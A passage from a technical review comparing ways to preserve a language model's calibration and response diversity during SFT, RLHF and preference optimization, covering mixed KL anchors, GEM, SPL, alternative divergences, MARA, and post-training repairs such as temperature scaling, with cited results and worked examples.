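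Longer training on a narrow reward can reduce diversity much more. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition math for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. This loss occurred even though the model started without an assistant's SFT and the reward was narrow.

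Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to later updates coming mostly from questions the model already answers well. Questions with seven or eight successes in eight attempts grew from 16 percent of the training weight at the beginning to 64 percent by the end. Even one success in eight suggests a success rate of about 1/8, which would already make a right answer in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on such a question can't improve this measure, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most often.

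RL-Zero may also have stayed diverse because it moved less from the base model. But one of the models that the Olmo developers trained for longer was more diverse than the base model on a set of programming problems, so more training doesn't always reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues don't report the models' KL divergence from the base model. Researchers could measure it from the published checkpoints, on math problems and story prompts, and check whether diversity fell where the policy had moved furthest.

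The most plausible explanation is that the starting point was diverse and training changed little outside the rewarded tasks. Karouzos and colleagues also list removing KL penalties, "as in RL-Zero", among the changes that could raise final diversity. Their results give this only weak support, since reinforcement learning without a penalty restored little diversity in the Think line and reduced it further in the Instruct line. The effect of removing a penalty should also depend on the anchor, because the penalty may have been keeping the policy close to a narrow SFT model or to a diverse base model.

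## Other ways to keep the base model's calibration and diversity

Instead of replacing an SFT anchor with a base model, developers can combine the two anchors, preserve more calibration and diversity during SFT, change the objective of preference optimization, or correct the assistant after training. Several of these methods have better experimental support than the base anchor, though most teams measured only calibration or only diversity.

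### Anchoring to both models

The objective can penalize distance from the base model with weight w and distance from the SFT model with weight 1 − w:

E[r] − β [ w·KL(π ‖ π_base) + (1 − w)·KL(π ‖ π_SFT) ]

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this has the same solution as a single penalty towards a combined anchor:

π_mix(y) = π_base(y)^w · π_SFT(y)^(1−w) / F

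The combined anchor is a weighted geometric mean of the two models, and the constant F makes its probabilities sum to 1. The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The two forms of the penalty differ only by ln F, which doesn't depend on the policy.

If the base model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.70 and the SFT model with probability 0.90, their odds are 2.33 and 9. With equal weights, the mixed anchor's odds are √(2.33 × 9) = 4.58, which is a probability of 0.82 and lies halfway between the two models in log-odds. The mixed anchor is therefore equivalent to a base anchor with half of the SFT anchor's bonus for responses that SFT made more likely. At a low β that bonus is small, so neither mixing the anchors nor choosing between them makes much difference.

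A geometric mean gives an answer a high probability only if both models do. If the SFT model gives "no" a probability of 0.0001 and the base model gives it 0.30, the mixed anchor gives it 0.0065. An arithmetic mean would give it 0.15. The same paper shows that the arithmetic mean is the combined anchor when the penalty is a forward KL divergence, KL(anchor ‖ policy).

An ordinary average also keeps little of the base model's variety when the base model rarely answers at all. In the earlier fruit example, the base model names a fruit 5 percent of the time and the SFT model 99 percent. Their average names a fruit 52 percent of the time, but the SFT model contributes 95 percent of that probability, so the effective number of fruits is 2.9, about the same as for the SFT model alone. The geometric mean names a fruit 69 percent of the time and has 3.3 effective fruits, roughly midway between the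 SFT model's 2.9 and the base model's 3.6. It keeps more of the base model's variety, but also some of its tendency to continue the worksheet.

An experiment with two anchors used the ordinary average. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model that answers questions about images, either briefly or after long reasoning. One anchor, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, writes short answers, and the other, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reasons at length. The team collected responses from both models in advance, weighted them by reward and fine-tuned on them:

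| Anchor | Long reasoning on three tests | Score on MathVision | Average words on MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer model | 1.9% | 0.301 | 475 |
| Reasoning model | 97.4% | 0.439 | 5,902 |
| Average of both | 24.1% | 0.606 | 1,058 |

Anchoring to either model alone nearly eliminated the other model's kind of response, while anchoring to their average kept both. The method needs careful weighting, because 70 percent of the collected responses came from the short-answer model but the intended anchor weighted the two models equally. Without a correction for this mismatch, the share of long reasoning fell to 0.13 percent and the MathVision score fell to 0.260.

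Both anchors were finished assistants, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure the calibration of the answers or the variety of responses to one prompt. The result may not carry over to a base model and an SFT model, where some responses would continue the document and others would answer the user. The reward would remove the continuations, and nearly all the remaining probability would come from the SFT model.

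### Losing less during SFT

If SFT removes calibration or diversity, developers can change SFT itself and still use the resulting model as the anchor. For example, they can add a KL penalty towards the base model to the SFT loss. Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and every demonstration says "yes". Ordinary SFT pushes the probability towards 1. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at 0.95 when the penalty's weight β is 0.5, and at 0.81 when β is 2.

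Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested such a penalty on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on math and programming and measured changes in other behavior, such as truthfulness, refusals and agreement with users' mistaken views. The average change was 4.68 percentage points without a penalty, 3.80 at β = 0.1 and 2.29 at β = 0.5. The penalty also reduced some improvements, since it applies to any movement away from the anchor.

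The anchors in this experiment were instruction-tuned models, and the team measured neither calibration nor diversity. With a base model as the anchor, the penalty would also make it harder for the model to learn to answer plain requests, as it does in preference optimization. The experiment does show that a KL penalty can limit side effects during SFT, before a narrow SFT model becomes the anchor for the next stage.

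GEM, the alternative SFT loss from Li and colleagues, has more direct evidence on diversity. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the demonstration. Cross-entropy raises that token's raw score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other scores in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest form of GEM lowers only the most likely token's score, so other plausible tokens keep more of their probability.

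The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, for three epochs with each loss:

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programming problems solved in 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Programming problems solved in one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Chat score, single response | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Average loss on six general tests | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

GEM thus increased variety while barely reducing the quality of single responses. Its effect on calibration is less certain. The experiments used a softer form of GEM whose optimum is the distribution of the training data flattened by a temperature of about 1.43. If the answer is "yes" in 70 percent of the demonstrations for a type of question, the optimal model answers "yes" 64 percent of the time. Cross-entropy would give exactly 70 percent with enough data. GEM could still improve calibration after a short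 SFT run on limited data, where cross-entropy tends to produce overconfidence, but Li and colleagues didn't report whether it does.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

The extra pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective protected some of the base model's abilities during RLHF. The term is

γ · E[ln π(x)]

The average runs over pretraining texts x, and γ was 27.8. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed.

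Ouyang and colleagues added training on pretraining text to RLHF because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some public tests. With a suitable weight γ on this training, the model recovered its losses on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, with little loss of reward. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β instead reduced reward a lot and never fully recovered the scores. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with pretrained GPT-3 as the anchor. In this rare test of a true base-model anchor, training on pretraining text worked better than a stronger penalty towards either anchor, but the test measured accuracy and reward, not calibration or diversity.

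Adding a cross-entropy term on pretraining text may help calibration, because that loss made the base model calibrated. The benefit may depend on the prompt. A test with five worked examples resembles a pretraining document, while a plain request in a chat template doesn't, so the policy might stay calibrated on the test but become overconfident on the request. The term is unlikely to make the assistant's stories more varied unless the diversity it preserves in documents carries over to conversations.

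### Separating entropy from the anchor

A KL penalty contains both a bonus for entropy and a pull towards responses that the anchor finds likely, and β controls both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives the two parts separate weights:

E[r] + α·H(π) + β·Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

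The optimal policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. A larger α makes rewards count for less and flattens the anchor's distribution.

In the earlier tea example, 70 percent of people prefer tea, but the policy with the SFT anchor chose it 2.3 or 98 percent of the time, depending on β. With the same anchor, α = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL chooses tea 60 percent of the time. If the anchor is instead a base model that chooses tea 30 percent of the time, SPL chooses it 68 percent of the time. Both results are close to people's preferences, so the choice of anchor matters less with SPL.

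Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but their formula supports only the narrower claim that one coefficient can't set the anchor's strength and the amount of variety independently.

In effect, SPL applies a temperature of α/β to whole responses. Ordinary sampling applies a temperature to each token, so the chance of including an unsuitable token grows with the length of the text. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 percent at each step, 90 percent of 100-token responses contain none. If a higher temperature raises that probability to 1 percent, only 37 percent contain none. SPL can make a response with an unusual plot more likely without doing so to the same extent for a response with a nonsense word, provided the anchor and the reward rank the nonsense much lower.

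The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data with DPO and with SPL, keeping β at 0.1. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat every other sampling method they tried in six. Quality fell when α was large, but most responses were still readable even at α/β = 11.

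On math, SPL's benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem. DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL did better when the model had many attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate with 128. Varied attempts help when the model's most likely approach fails, but otherwise they waste effort.

Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Their starting model, which they call a base model, was Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat. Compared with that model, DPO worsened calibration and SPL at higher values of α improved it, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The experiment therefore shows that SPL can undo DPO's damage to calibration, but not how close the result comes to a pretrained model. SPL also has no built-in way to find the right α for factual questions, and too large a value would flatten well-calibrated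 probabilities and make the model underconfident.

### Other measures of distance

Developers can also keep the anchor and change how they measure distance from it. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, the paper with the flawed calibration theorem, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's conversations with six penalties. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt. Accuracy here is how often the model favored the response that people had chosen, so guessing would score 50 percent. Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses, and lower values mean more variety:

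| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (reverse) KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α-divergence, 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

The α-divergences are a family of penalties that runs from reverse KL, the usual choice, at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. Forward KL gave the most diversity, but its accuracy beat guessing by only a quarter as much as reverse KL's did. Part of the difference in diversity may reflect how much the models learned. The same coefficient restrains a policy more under some penalties than others, and a policy that has learned little from the preferences will keep more of its original entropy. A fairer comparison would match the policies on accuracy and then compare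 their diversity.

Results from training with verifiable rewards are more favorable. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to keep the policy close to its initial version. With forward KL, this amounts to fine-tuning on the initial model's own responses during reinforcement learning, which the paper calls rehearsal. In tests on math and database queries with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the paper reports higher accuracy than GRPO, both in one attempt and over several. The method also reduced forgetting on other tasks. It saves some computation because the initial model can generate its responses in advance.

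The paper describes the usual KL penalty as a primary cause of lost diversity. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas for the optimal policy, since both kinds of penalty preserve the anchor's odds between equally rewarded answers. Sampling during training is a more plausible explanation. The usual penalty is estimated from the policy's current responses, so an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the estimate. With rehearsal, the policy keeps training on that answer as often as the initial model gave it.

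Whether this has drawbacks is still in dispute. *SAGE* (2026) groups forward KL with other methods that loosen the anchor, such as removing the penalty or reducing it over time. It says these methods can increase the range of problems a model solves but often make training unstable or lower single-attempt accuracy.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. It starts from a good response that is likely under the anchor, then raises the rewards of less likely good responses until r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) is the same for all of them. Suppose the four fruits are equally good and β is 0.05. With the base model as the anchor, "fig" needs a bonus of 0.05 × ln(0.40/0.10) = 0.07 to become as likely as "apple". With a narrower SFT model that gives "apple" a probability of 0.85 and "fig" 0.01, the bonus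 is 0.22. The optimal policy then has four effective answers under either anchor, more than the base model's 3.6.

The MARA paper tests the method on language models with verifiable and nonverifiable rewards, and on a model that designs molecules. It reports greater diversity with no loss of quality under both forward and reverse KL penalties. But the method changes only the target of training, so a bonus for an answer has no effect if the policy never samples that answer. It also depends on a reliable threshold for what counts as good. The log-probabilities of long, equally good responses can differ by tens of nats under the anchor, so the largest bonuses go to the least likely responses that pass the threshold, including any bad ones that the reward model scores too highly.

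MARA makes good answers equally common instead of preserving the base model's proportions. If a user asks for a typical fruit, the model will name less typical ones, such as figs, too often. There is also no reason to expect better calibration, because giving all acceptable answers equal probability doesn't show which is more likely to be true.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's probability, aiming for probabilities proportional to the rewards. Training has to treat the divisor as a constant, because otherwise the objective is the average of r/p under the policy, which equals the sum of all rewards and doesn't depend on the policy. With a constant divisor, training maximizes Σ r(y) ln p(y), and the solution is proportional to r. Raising the KL coefficient β then moves the policy from that solution towards the anchor. Because the penalty is no longer needed to prevent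 collapse, developers can choose β according to how much of the anchor's behavior they want.

### Repair after training

The simplest way to repair calibration is temperature scaling. A developer chooses the temperature that minimizes calibration error on a set of questions with known answers. This method repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF policy at a temperature of 2.5. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

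Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared it with brief fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, applies the cross-entropy loss to the letter of the right answer. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the three datasets used for training, and on a science test from outside them:

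| Model | Before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | Science: before | Science: temperature | Science: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better on the familiar datasets, but temperature scaling was as good or better on the science test for two of the four models. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Xiao and colleagues measured the error in all four options' probabilities instead of only the top option's, temperature scaling did better on the familiar datasets for every model.

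Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on those datasets. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned model's chat responses over the original model's between 46 and 62 percent of the time, so fine-tuning did little harm to general quality. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised Llama's accuracy from 62 to 83 percent, but its ECE was 0.090. Training on calibration error alone produced an almost perfectly calibrated model that guessed at random.

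Neither repair is likely to restore varied responses. The earlier example of four equally good answers shows why a temperature can't. A small reward bonus at β = 0.05 raised the first answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.97. A temperature of 6.9 brings it back to 0.40, which is enough to calibrate the top answer. But the other three probabilities become 0.21, 0.20 and 0.18, where the base model had 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The bonus multiplied the first answer's odds by a constant, whereas a temperature raises all odds to a power, so it can't reverse the change exactly.

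The problem is worse for an answer that has nearly vanished. Suppose a good answer now has a probability of one in a million, and so does each of 1,000 unsuitable tokens. Changing the temperature keeps equal probabilities equal, so the unsuitable tokens together remain 1,000 times as common as the good answer at every setting. At a temperature of 4, they make up about 97 percent of samples and the good answer about 0.1 percent. Researchers can avoid this on a multiple-choice test by discarding everything except the four letters before they rescale the probabilities, but they have no such list of acceptable responses for a story.

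### Using the base model at inference

To keep the base model's calibration, a developer who still has that model can have the assistant write the answer and the base model, prompted with worked examples, supply the probability. On the questions where "yes" is correct 70 percent of the time, the assistant may give "yes" a probability of 0.945, but the developer can report the base model's 0.70. This avoids the main difficulty with using the base model as the anchor, because it needs to be calibrated only on a prompt chosen to suit it. The method works best when both models know the same facts and the answers are short, since base models are well calibrated on short answers.

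The two models' probabilities can also be combined:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1−λ) · π_tuned(y)^λ

If the tuned policy is optimal for a base-model anchor with KL coefficient β, this formula gives the optimal policy for coefficient β/λ. If the anchor was the SFT model, the formula gives the optimal policy for a mixed anchor with weight 1 − λ on the base model, again at β/λ. A developer could try many combinations of anchor and β after a single training run. The equivalence is exact only for whole responses from a fully trained policy, and programs that combine probabilities one token at a time only approximate it.

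Multiplying the two models' probabilities won't restore an answer that the assistant almost never gives. If "fig" has a probability of 10 percent in the base model and one in a million in the assistant, equal weights still give it only about 0.05 percent. For variety, it would be more promising to have the base model write several drafts and the assistant choose or edit them, since a draft can contain an idea that the assistant would never propose. The assistant's preferences could still narrow the final selection. All these methods require running two models, and Xiao and colleagues point out that developers often have access only to the finished assistant.

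### Which property each method protects

The table separates measured effects from what the mathematics predicts:

| Method | Calibration | Diversity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of both anchors | Intermediate, by theory | Intermediate, by theory | Some of the base model's failure to answer |
| KL penalty during SFT | Not measured | Not measured | Smaller improvements from SFT |
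| GEM | Not measured | Improved | Flattens the data's true frequencies |
| Pretraining text in RLHF | Not measured | Not measured | More training computation |
| SPL | Improved over DPO | Improved | Worse on easy and medium math |
| Forward KL in DPO | No clear benefit | Improved | Much weaker preference learning |
| Forward KL with verifiable rewards | Not measured | More problems solved over several attempts | Disputed |
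| MARA | No benefit expected | Improved | Needs a reliable test of quality |
| Temperature scaling | Improved | Little use in long responses | Labeled questions |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Improved | Not measured | Labeled questions and more training |
| Base-model probabilities at inference | Should improve on short answers | Limited | A second model |

SPL is the only method here with measured gains in both calibration and diversity. With other methods, developers can correct confidence in short answers after training with only a few thousand labeled questions, whichever anchor they used. Lost diversity is much harder to recover, so it is a better reason than calibration to intervene during SFT and preference optimization.
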